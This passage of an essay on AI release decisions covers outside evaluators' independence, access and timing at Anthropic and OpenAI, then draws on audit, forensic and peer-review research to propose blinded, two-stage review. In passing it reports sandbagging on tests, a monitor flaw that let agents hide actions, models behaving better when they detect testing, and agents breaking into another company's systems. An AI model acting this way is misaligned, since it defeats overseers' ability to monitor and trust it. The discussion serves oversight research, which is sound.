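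For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI gave biology experts a version of the model that answers any request, even a harmful one, and let them try their own scenarios. The experts scored how much the model would help someone like themselves compared with a beginner. The biologist in the invented case could have used such a trial to explore the laboratory work the main test left out, but her score for beginners would still have been an expert's guess about what beginners can do.

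### Who picks, pays and edits

An outside evaluator can depend on a company almost as much as an employee does. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* points out that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. An evaluator who hopes for another invitation therefore has a reason not to annoy them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

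Qualified people with no ties to the industry are also hard to find. Andrew Freedman, whose non-profit Fathom campaigns for laws on independent verification, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, said that people with the right expertise have probably met during their careers. METR has disclosed that it works out of a research centre that also hosts AI company staff, and that some people involved in one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with company staff. Disclosing such ties helps a chief executive decide how much weight to give a favourable finding, but it does not remove the ties.

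OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline payment. It says payment never depends on the result. This removes the most obvious incentive to give a favorable assessment, but the hope of another contract could still influence assessors.

METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*, though companies give it access to models and free use of them. Its *Updates* records that it raised commitments of around $71 million in six months of 2026. But METR still depends on companies for access to unreleased models, and a company can withdraw that access. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR acknowledged that its need for good relationships with companies affected its work. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions (passages that a company removes before publication), and in some cases it refrained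 from making an unflattering claim. A chief executive should assume that less candid evaluators face the same pressure.

Too little time can also weaken a finding. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological abilities, agreed with OpenAI that it would have five business days to examine Astra before release. It reduced the scope of its work, then got only four days. NPR notes that AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators' working conditions, says at least 20 business days are often necessary. An evaluator with four days can run a test she has already prepared, but she has little time to design another if the results look odd. Her report may then be reassuring mainly because she couldn't look further.

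The access evaluators get matters as much as the time they have. For some evaluations, OpenAI has given outsiders versions of its models with fewer safeguards and let them read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, which can reveal that the model is deliberately doing badly on a test. But evaluators learn little about the company's own defences from access to the model alone. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher into OpenAI for three weeks to attack the system that monitors its AI agents. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. Assessors who had read only OpenAI's description of the system would probably have missed it.

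OpenAI received a 61-page report on that exercise, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. Under the contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025, evaluators must get written approval before publishing research from the work, and confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

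Letting an evaluator publish her conclusion can protect the chief executive as well as the public. If company staff summarise a confidential report and soften its main warning, the evaluator may never find out. A published conclusion gives the chief executive something to compare with the summary, and makes it harder for the company to ignore the evaluator.

### Findings that arrive too late

METR has reviewed several reports in which Anthropic argues that the risk from its models is low. For the first review, published in October 2025, Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts, and METR obtained further evidence in writing and in conversation. Both Anthropic's report and METR's review went through several revisions as a result. This exchange probably improved the report, but through it METR also helped shape the document it was judging.

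The reviews have often come too late to affect a release. METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February version of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developers, but published the review on 12 March, when the model was already public. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research, partly because of weaknesses in a staff survey. A chief executive needs to hear objections like this before deciding whether to release a model, because it is hard to withdraw once millions of people use it.

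METR also tests some models before release, including GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September. A company could combine the two approaches by sending an outsider its full safety argument along with the model, and waiting for the reply before deciding whether to release it.

### What became of the September promise

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same. These *embedded evaluators* were to have access similar to an employee's, so they could watch a model during training and talk to the people building it. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) adds that they could check whether a company keeps its safety commitments.

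Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as a partner on 18 September, and each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic said it would fund Accenture's work directly, but that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources". On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter saying that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Accenture does not appear to meet that condition, because it has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to other companies.

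METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes closer to the promise. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. According to Reuters, six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly without revealing the redacted material. SecureBio, which has its own arrangement with Anthropic, needs the company's approval to publish.

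The terms soon led to a public disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published a broader study the same day, 5 November. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the study's central estimate that AI capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times.

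METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers speed up their AI research, which is a reasonable concern. But Anthropic's leaders can check much of METR's reasoning that other experts can't, so the assessment may be more useful to them than to the public.

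The four organisations that OpenAI named on 16 November were Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. A six-person Apollo team will work within OpenAI for four months, investigating whether models covertly work against their developers. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that Apollo may study only the models, periods and questions it has agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can interview and may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, though it has agreed not to hide data merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from an interview only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

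The other agreements vary. METR can set its own priorities, but only within OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards). OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than METR had proposed. Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's own tests and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce and OpenAI also plan a longer study in early 2027 that will cover how test results inform release decisions. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models mainly for OpenAI's researchers, which sounds more like technical help than an outside check.

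Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the evaluators have far less access than an employee. They can't read the company's internal chat, for example, and none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn also think the company has retreated from Altman's pledge. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes a similar criticism and adds that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of the outside teams. Mother Jones' publisher is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the published terms support the article's complaint about access.

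OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase and plans further embedded work, so it may still keep the promise. By late November, Anthropic had largely kept its own promise with METR, and OpenAI had agreed to several useful but restricted studies.

### Government testers and the law

Government testers don't depend on fees from the companies whose models they test. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are public bodies that test models, and OpenAI says in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* that it was among the first companies to sign voluntary agreements with both. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) surveyed AI companies, OpenAI answered that its outside testers, including these two bodies, had received early versions of o3 as well as the final candidates for launch, so they could report problems while OpenAI still had time to act on them.

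Government testers face some pressure too. A company that gives them access voluntarily can withdraw it, and their government may want its country's AI industry to succeed. But a salaried civil servant has less to lose from one unwelcome finding than a small firm that needs the next contract, and a government may also have information about threats that private evaluators can't get.

| Arrangement | What the evaluators see | Who controls publication | When the finding arrives |
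|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's external testing programme | Early versions of models, with deeper access for some tests | OpenAI approves publications in writing | Before release |
| METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports | The unredacted report and other private material | METR publishes; Anthropic can redact | Often after release |
| METR inside Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | METR publishes; Anthropic can require narrow redactions | During continuing work inside the company |
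| Apollo inside OpenAI | Agreed models, periods and questions | Apollo publishes; OpenAI can limit supporting evidence | During a four-month pilot |
| UK and US government testing of OpenAI's o3 | Early versions and final candidates | OpenAI reports findings "where possible and relevant" | Before release |

European law adds some pressure to use outside evaluators. Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories commit to having qualified, independent outsiders evaluate models that pose the most serious risks. They can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they searched early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. NPR describes outside evaluation under the AI Act as a recommendation.

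In September 2026, the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. The accord is voluntary, and that wording leaves open who chooses the evaluator, who pays, and whether the company may edit the findings. Kokotajlo wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

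Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, argue that AI companies shouldn't be the only ones deciding what is safe enough, just as food and drug manufacturers aren't allowed to be the sole judges of their products' safety. They would have independent bodies go beyond testing and help set the level of risk at which a company must refuse to release a model.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

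Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat once chose and paid their own auditors, much as AI companies do now. A factory likely to pollute heavily had to hire a private auditor to measure its emissions and report them to the state regulator.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that tested a different system with 473 plants. The researchers randomly selected about half of the plants for new rules and left the others under the old ones. Under the new rules, they assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

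Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot in smoke, but the engineers' measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit, which suggests that auditors were writing down whatever number would make the client appear to comply. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations.

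Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new rules. The improvement therefore didn't come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. But the researchers changed selection, payment and checking together, so the experiment can't show how much each change would have achieved alone.

AI evaluation lacks nearly all of these protections. Companies choose their evaluators, and no central fund pays them. No independent body routinely repeats a random sample of their tests or pays them more for being right. METR comes closest to financial independence because it raises its own money, and the pooled funding that Anthropic supports would move other evaluators in the same direction.

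Random assignment would be harder with so few qualified organisations, because an open draw might send virus specialists to test a model's hacking skills. A draw among the organisations qualified in each subject could still work. Checking an assessment's accuracy is a harder problem, because nobody can measure today whether a model's safety filter will hold for a year, whereas an engineer can measure smoke from the same chimney again. A second team could at least rerun a random tenth of an evaluator's tests, which would catch careless or slanted work even if it couldn't show that the overall judgment was right.

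### Three objections to outsiders

Company staff may object that outsiders don't know enough to judge. The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, partly supports this objection. The investigators at first had two days on site and ended up with six, according to Mother Jones, and there was so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. But OpenAI could have given them more days, and a company can't fairly exclude outsiders for ignorance it caused by limiting their access. Even with generous access, outsiders will lack some of the knowledge that staff gain from years of working with a company's systems. A panel therefore needs insiders too, and the chief executive can ask them to respond in writing to an outsider's finding while leaving the finding itself unchanged.

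Security is a serious concern because evaluators could take trade secrets to a rival, and tests can themselves cause harm. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that two outside testing partners had identified incidents in which a model's activity went beyond a test's intended boundaries. METR says that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models earlier that year and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information.

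Evaluators can reduce these risks. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and restricts who can see the most sensitive material. For the summer exercise at OpenAI, the researchers had escorts and used company computers that never left the building. These precautions slow the work, and an escort may discourage employees from speaking frankly. The precautions are still better than keeping outsiders away from the evidence, especially when the company's own agents have also escaped their tests.

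The hardest objection is that nobody yet knows how to test these systems well. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood, told NPR it is very hard to be sure that results apply much beyond the specific test settings. Models can increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and may behave better as a result. Testing methods also go out of date quickly. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, whereas newer systems can carry out long tasks on their own.

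A company's internal tests have the same weaknesses, so poor methods are no reason to rely on insiders alone. If nobody knows which method works best, a company has more reason to use several. But an immature test can do extra harm when an outsider runs it, because people may trust a weak result if it is called "independent". Apollo plans to list the questions it couldn't assess at OpenAI, and a chief executive should ask every evaluator for such a list.

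### Whether an AI reviewer adds an opinion

An AI reviewer seems like an easy way to enlarge a panel because it can read thousands of pages overnight and has no bonus that depends on the launch. The chief executive could ask three models from three companies to examine the test report and count their answers as three more opinions.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason not to treat different language models as independent assessors. The study compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question had four options and the models picked wrong answers at random, they would match only a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors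 even when they came from different companies.

A strong AI reviewer may therefore share blind spots with other strong reviewers, and with the model it is reviewing. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, and that models' mistakes became more alike as their abilities improved. Both studies used models that are now old, and answering exam questions differs from reviewing a safety case. But if more capable models do tend to make the same mistakes, waiting for better reviewers won't solve the problem. Three AI reviewers whose errors had a correlation of 0.6 would provide about as much information as 1.4 reviewers whose errors were unrelated.

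AI reviewers also make mistakes that a careful person would catch. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the Hugging Face investigators, wrote that their AI agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". Even so, the agents let three people search far more material than they could have read themselves in six days.

At present, an AI reviewer is most useful for that kind of search. If it finds a suspicious line in a log, the security engineer can open the log and check. If it only says that the model seems safe, he has nothing to check, and the chief executive shouldn't count its approval as another vote. A company could test whether an AI reviewer adds anything by planting known mistakes in old test reports and asking both people and the AI to look for them. If the AI finds mistakes that the people miss, it is worth including in the process, but otherwise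 it adds little except speed.

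## Deciding what each assessor may see

A company can choose good assessors and still bias their opinions by sending them the wrong material. Suppose that in the invented case the chief executive's office emails all eight assessors the same folder. It contains the test results, but also a summary in which the chief scientist concludes that the model is safe, a slide with the launch date and a forecast of first-quarter revenue. The biologist reads the summary first because it is short, so she knows what the most respected person in the company thinks of the model's answers before she reads them.

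*Blinding* means withholding facts that an assessor doesn't need for a judgment and that could bias it. In *No Peeking*, a defence of blinding in scientific review, Ballantyne and Celniker count information as relevant to a task only if it is good evidence for answering the question the task poses. They point out that the same fact can be irrelevant at one stage of a review and relevant at the next. A reviewer who is asked whether a study's method is sound doesn't need its results, and may go easy on the method if she likes them. She needs the results later, to judge the conclusions.

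Before deciding which parts of the file each assessor may see, the company has to write down what it is asking each of them. It might ask the biologist how much the model could help a beginner make a dangerous virus if it had no filter. It might ask the security engineer how long the filter would hold against a determined attacker. The engineer needs to see the filter's design to answer his question, but it would distract the biologist, whose question assumes there is no filter.

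### Sorting the release file

The biologist needs the raw results from the start, including the tasks, the model's full answers, the number of attempts and any runs that went wrong. A score alone isn't enough, because somebody has already decided what counted as a correct answer.

An assessor can be told about the planned safeguards after she has assessed the model without them. If she already knows that a filter will block questions about viruses, she may worry less about what the model could do without it, and then the chief executive won't find out how much the model's safety depends on the filter.

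Assessors should also wait to see the testing team's conclusion. It is relevant, because the team knows the test best, but it can change how assessors interpret the evidence. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an experiment in which people compared a criminal's face with possible matches from a computer search. Participants thought a face looked more similar when they believed the software had found a strong resemblance, although the researchers had assigned those ratings at random. None of the candidates was the criminal, but 74% of participants picked one. Similarly, a biologist who knows that the model scored below the company's danger threshold might read a worrying answer as harmless.

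The file can usually omit the authors' names and ranks. The biologist may want to know whether the people who designed the test had ever worked in a virology laboratory, but a line about their qualifications would be enough.

The chief executive has to weigh the launch date, the commercial stakes and the leadership's preference, but they are not evidence about what the model can do. Sometimes they involve a fact the assessors need. If the company plans to launch before it has finished the filter, the engineer needs to know which parts will be missing, but not the date. If the chief executive favours release because he has read that rival models already give the same help, the assessors should get the report he read, but not his conclusion.

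### Five fingerprint experts

After the 2004 Madrid train bombings, the FBI matched a fingerprint from the investigation to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer who had nothing to do with the attack. Several other experts confirmed the match, and authorities arrested him before the mistake was discovered.

*Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (Dror, Charlton and Péron, 2006) used the Madrid case to test whether background information could make experts contradict themselves. The researchers recruited five fingerprint experts with an average of 17 years' experience. From the archives, they retrieved a pair of prints that each expert had declared a match in 2000. Two other experts, who knew nothing about the study, confirmed all five matches. A colleague then gave each participant their own old pair and said it was the one the FBI had wrongly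 matched in the Madrid case. The participants had agreed months earlier to take part in a covert test, but they didn't know that this was it. They were told to ignore the background and look only at the prints.

One expert again declared a match. Three now said the prints definitely did not match, and the fifth said there was too little information to decide.

The study tested only five examiners and had no comparison group that saw its old prints again without the story. Examiners contradict their own earlier verdicts about 10% of the time anyway, according to research cited by Kassin, Dror and Kukucka (2013). If each of the five had a 10% chance of changing their verdict, at least four would do so in only about one experiment in 2,200. Even if the chance were 30%, to allow for the five years that had passed, this would happen only about 3% of the time. Coincidence is therefore a poor explanation,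 but the study doesn't show how often experts give way to weaker hints, such as a launch date, because the story about Madrid practically gave away the answer.

Dror's group had earlier found that emotional background information affected students' judgments of unclear prints but had little effect when the prints clearly matched or didn't. If assessors respond similarly, blinding will matter much more for a model with mixed results than for one that fails every dangerous task. The problem extends beyond fingerprints. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review that found 29 studies, across 14 forensic disciplines, in which experts' expectations influenced their conclusions.

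### Sequential unmasking

Forensic scientists developed *sequential unmasking* for information that an expert needs but shouldn't see too early. In *Interpretation errors in DNA profiling*, Krane summarises the original 2008 proposal that analysts should reach conclusions about a crime-scene sample before they look at a suspect's DNA. A 2015 paper added that they should write those conclusions down.

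In a faint sample, a signal could be either DNA or noise. An analyst who knows the suspect's profile may decide the signal is DNA because it fits the profile, and then treat the fit as evidence against the suspect. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI's laboratory put more emphasis on working in a fixed order partly because an official inquiry had found this kind of circular reasoning in the Mayfield case.

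For a release decision, the procedure would have four steps:

1. The assessor examines the evidence without the context.
2. She records her judgment, her reasons and how confident she is, and hands in the record.
3. She receives the context.
4. She records any change and the reason for it, leaving the first record as it was.

The record should include the biologist's confidence because context can make her more certain without changing her verdict. If she moves from "probably safe, but I'm unsure" to "certainly safe" after reading the chief scientist's summary, the chief executive would want to know.

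*Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* explains that the forensic version also limits what examiners may change once they have seen the suspect's material. A release panel would probably do better to allow any change but require a reason. A testing team may be able to show an assessor that she misunderstood a result, whereas a suspect's profile can't reveal what was in a crime-scene sample.

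In *Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded (LSU-E)*, Dror and Kukucka (2021) extended the method to expert decisions in general and also set the order in which experts should see contextual information. According to *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, experts should start with the information that is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. *Operation makalu air crash* applies these criteria to dental identification of the dead. For example, a photograph of the teeth should come before a written dental chart because it is usually more objective.

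The criteria can conflict. The testing team's conclusion is highly relevant to the biologist but also the item most likely to sway her. She should probably read it last, because a day's delay does little harm and she can't forget it once she has read it.

The fingerprint experiment shows that experts need some protection from context. Dror and colleagues did not test sequential unmasking, so we can't conclude from their experiment that the procedure makes experts more accurate.

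### The same paper under different names

Experiments in scientific publishing show how much a prestigious name can change the way experts read a document. *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) reports the clearest one. A journal editor invited more than 3,300 researchers to review a finance paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, a junior researcher at the same institute. Some saw only Smith's name on the manuscript, some only Inoua's and some no name. The main comparison used 313 reviewers whose invitations had named nobody, so an author's fame could not have influenced their decision to take part.

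| Name on the manuscript | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor changes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobel laureate | 23% | 59% |
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Junior researcher | 65% | 10% |

Reviewers who saw the laureate's name were also more likely to agree that the data supported the conclusions, though everyone had the same data. They seem to have trusted Smith. Fear and flattery are unlikely explanations, because he would never learn who had reviewed the paper.

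The experiment can't show which reviewers were right, because nobody knows how good the paper was. It also involved only one paper and one very famous man. But it suggests that hiding names would protect junior staff as well as limit the influence of senior staff. A worrying test result might get less attention with a new engineer's name on it than with no name.

Kanu Okike, an orthopaedic surgeon, and his colleagues invented a study, put five subtle errors in it and sent it to 119 reviewers for an orthopaedics journal to see whether they would find the errors (Medical Xpress, *Single-blind vs double-blind peer review and effect of author prestige*, 2016). Some reviewers saw two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons named as the authors, and 87% of these reviewers recommended acceptance, compared with 68% of those who saw no names.

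Hiding the names made reviewers less generous but did not help them find errors. Both groups found fewer than one of the five errors on average, Okike told Retraction Watch in *Reviewers may rate papers differently when blinded to authors’ identities* (2016). He also said that several earlier randomised trials had found no bias towards known authors. A company that removes names from its file still needs assessors with enough time and skill to find what is wrong with it.

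*Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) studied 500 papers submitted to a computer science conference. Nearly every paper went to two reviewers who could see the authors' names and two who couldn't. Among papers that the blinded reviewers rated equally good, a reviewer who saw the names had 1.63 times the odds of recommending acceptance if an author was famous, 1.58 times if one came from a top university and 2.10 times if one came from a top company. If a paper would otherwise have a 20% chance of a favourable review, a famous author would raise that to about 29%, and an author from a top company to about 34%.

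This is weaker evidence of bias than Huber and colleagues' experiment. Reviewers could express interest in particular papers, so those who saw the names may have received papers by people whose work they already liked. The two blinded scores are also a rough measure of quality, since blinded reviewers of the same paper often disagreed. If famous authors tend to write better papers, part of the gap may reflect merit that the blinded reviewers missed. *The role of author identities in peer review* notes that other researchers have published concerns about the experiment's design and methods.

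One of the conference's smaller findings bears directly on sequential unmasking, because everyone could see the authors' names once the scores were in. The reviewers who had scored blind then changed 41 scores and the others changed 32, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The blinded reviewers also moved no further towards the average score than the others did. Learning the names after committing to a judgment doesn't seem to have swayed them, though the numbers are too small to rule out a modest effect.

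### What a name is worth

Even when an assessor is right to trust the chief scientist, the chief executive may count that trust twice, once through the assessor's judgment and once through his own, because he also knows who wrote the summary.

Suppose the test results alone make it twice as likely that the model is safe as that it is dangerous, and the chief scientist's reputation justifies tripling those odds. A biologist who has seen the chief scientist's name reports odds of 6 to 1. The chief executive also trusts the chief scientist, so he triples the odds again and gets 18 to 1. He now thinks there is a 5% chance that the model is dangerous, when the right figure is 14%. If the biologist had not seen the name, she would have reported 2 to 1, and the chief executive would have counted the reputation only once.

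In *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, Timothy Pleskac and his colleagues compared ratings of 530 conference submissions by reviewers who knew the authors' names and reviewers who didn't. The reviewers who knew the names favoured submissions with more senior coauthors. Yet both sets of ratings predicted about equally well which papers would eventually be published. Disagreement among reviewers was a much bigger influence than blinding, Pleskac said in INFORMS's *Does Hiding Author Names Make Science Fairer?* (2025).

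Blinding may increase disagreement. *Does double blind peer review reduce bias* (Information Matters, 2022) describes a computer science conference where reviewers' ratings of the same paper varied more when they couldn't see who had written it. The article calls this a loss of reliability, but it could be an improvement for a chief executive, because reviewers who all trust the same famous name will agree more often without knowing any more. The extra disagreement could also be noise, so he should look at the reasons for it before treating it as a sign of independent thought.

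### A release file in two stages

The company in the invented case could divide its file like this:

| Contents | Biologist | Security engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Biology tasks, full answers and failed runs | Stage one | Stage two |
| The filter's design and records of attacks on it | Stage two | Stage one |
| Who will be able to use the model, and how | Stage two | Stage one |
| Intelligence about likely attackers | Stage two | Stage one |
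| The testing teams' conclusions and the danger threshold | End of stage two | End of stage two |
| Authors' names and ranks | Withheld, with qualifications given instead | Withheld, with qualifications given instead |
| Launch date, revenue forecast and leadership's preference | Withheld | Withheld |

In stage one, the biologist reads the model's answers and writes down a 30% chance that the unfiltered model could get a beginner through the hardest laboratory steps. She adds that she isn't confident, because the test hardly covers those steps. In stage two, she answers the same question and also says whether she would release the model with the planned safeguards. The company should keep the two questions separate, because approving the release on the grounds that the filter looks strong doesn't mean she has changed her mind about what the model can do.

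Suppose she lowers her 30% to 15% at the end of stage two. If she explains that she realised from the testing team's report that she had misread three answers, the chief executive can ask someone to check them. If she writes instead that she trusts the team's experience with language models, he should count only her first figure as her own opinion.

The process needs a coordinator who isn't responsible for the launch. She would prepare the file, remove the names, collect the first judgments and only then send out stage two. She would also log who saw what and when. If an assessor needs to check a fact, such as whether a low score came from a broken tool, the coordinator could ask the testing team and send the written answer to everyone working on the same question.

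The coordinator could hide an alarming result by calling it biasing, or make a weak test look thorough by leaving out the failed runs. To prevent this, the company could allow her to delay or remove opinions, names and business information, but never data. An outside evaluator could compare the file with the original records. Assessors should get a list of the kinds of information she has withheld, and if she refuses a request for more, she should record her reason in the log.

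Companies must not use blinding as an excuse to give outsiders less access. The embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI need to talk to staff and explore the evidence for themselves, so they will hear what the company thinks. A company could let them gather evidence and also ask someone who has read only the file for a blinded judgment. That would cost more, but the chief executive would get a well-informed opinion from the evaluators and a second opinion that the company's staff had less chance to influence.

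### When people guess what the file leaves out

Removing a name doesn't always hide the author. *The effects of blinding on the quality of peer review* reports a randomised trial at a medical journal in which blinding worked for only 73% of reviewers. Tomkins and colleagues cite research in which software identified who wrote 40% to 50% of anonymous papers, and about 80% when the author was very prolific. An AI company may have only three people who could have written the biology report, and the biologist reading it probably knows them all.

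For staff like her, the coordinator can still hide which of the three wrote each part and what the chief scientist thinks of it. Outside assessors are easier to blind because they don't know the team's habits. The coordinator could also ask every assessor afterwards to guess the authors, the launch date and the leadership's preference. If most guess correctly, the company shouldn't describe the review as blinded.

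The model's identity is also hard to hide. Forensic laboratories sometimes use evidence line-ups, in which the examiner compares a trace with several samples, only one of which comes from the suspect. A coordinator could similarly mix the new model's answers with those of two older models and label the three sets A, B and C. The biologist would rate all three without knowing which model the company hopes to launch. This would also show whether she gives a low rating to an older model that the company knows to be weak. However, it would roughly triple her reading, and it would fail if the new model were so much better that she recognised it at once.

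Assessors can learn a launch date from rumours, marketing plans and their own deadlines. An evaluator who gets four days to examine a model can work out that the launch is close. A company could avoid giving that clue by allowing the same number of days for every review, whether or not a launch is planned, but employees who have seen the date on a calendar will still know it. Knowing the date puts less pressure on them than also knowing that the chief executive has promised it to investors, and he can at least avoid telling them about the promise.

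### What an assessor loses

An assessor who doesn't know the context may misjudge how much a danger matters in practice. The biologist might be alarmed by a detailed answer that anyone could find in a textbook, or unconcerned about a small improvement that would solve the one problem holding back a known criminal group. Her stage-one judgment therefore covers only what the model can do, and nobody should treat it as her advice on whether to release the model. She can't give that advice until she has seen the intelligence about attackers and the plans for access.

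She also loses the chance to talk to the authors at the start. A written question takes longer than a conversation, and she may not know what to ask. If she finds something that looks immediately dangerous, she should be able to report it without waiting for stage two.

Experts might also resent having information kept from them, though limited evidence from journals suggests that few would refuse to take part. When the Finnish Medical Journal began hiding authors' names, the share of invitations that led to a review barely changed, from 67% to 66%, according to *Peer reviewers' willingness to review, their recommendations and quality of reviews*. Safety assessors may object more than journal reviewers, because they may feel personally responsible for a disaster, whereas a reviewer can expect the editor and other reviewers to catch what she misses. Assessors are more likely to accept blinding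 if they know they will see all the safety evidence before they give their final advice.

None of these experiments involved releasing an AI model, so a company would have to test for itself whether a two-stage file is worth the delay. It could start with an old release whose problems it now understands and choose assessors who had not worked on it. One group could read the original file in full while another received it in two stages, and the company could compare how many of the known problems each group found.

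## Taking written judgments separately before any discussion

After the biologist has read her part of the file, the company needs her judgment before she hears anyone else's. It can ask her for a written page, but the page will be of little use unless the question is clear enough for her to answer and for someone else to check her answer later. The coordinator also needs a plan for the seven or eight pages she collects.

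### Writing the question

"Is the model safe?" is a poor question because two people can give the same answer and mean different things. A biologist might say yes because she doubts that a beginner could make a virus with the model's help this year. An engineer might say yes because he expects the company to notice an attack on the model's filter within a day. If both are wrong, nobody will be able to tell from their answers what each of them misjudged.

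Even carefully written questions can leave out details that experts need. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, asked cybersecurity experts to suppose that a particular hacking puzzle was the hardest one a language model could solve, and to estimate how likely a criminal group was to create working malware with the model's help. The experts wanted to know how well the victim was defended, how skilled the criminals were at using language models and how long they had. They also made different assumptions, for example about whether the model could solve the puzzle every time or had solved it only once. The researchers excluded two experts' answers because those experts had misunderstood the question.

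The engineer in the invented case could answer something like this:

> Suppose the company releases the model to all paying customers with the filter described in the file, and leaves the filter unchanged for 90 days. What is the probability that, within those 90 days, someone outside the company reports, publishes or is caught using a way to get past the filter that works on at least five of the ten test questions in the file?

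The company worries more about deaths than about broken filters, but answers to a question about deaths would be almost impossible to check, since a dangerous model may do no visible harm for years. A broken filter is an earlier step towards the same harm, and the company can find out about it within months. A question about broken filters still leaves out attackers who are never caught, so the true risk is somewhat higher than the answer.

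The question can also be answered only if the company releases the model. The coordinator could therefore add a question that the company can answer with or without a release, such as whether two hired hackers would get past the filter in 100 hours.

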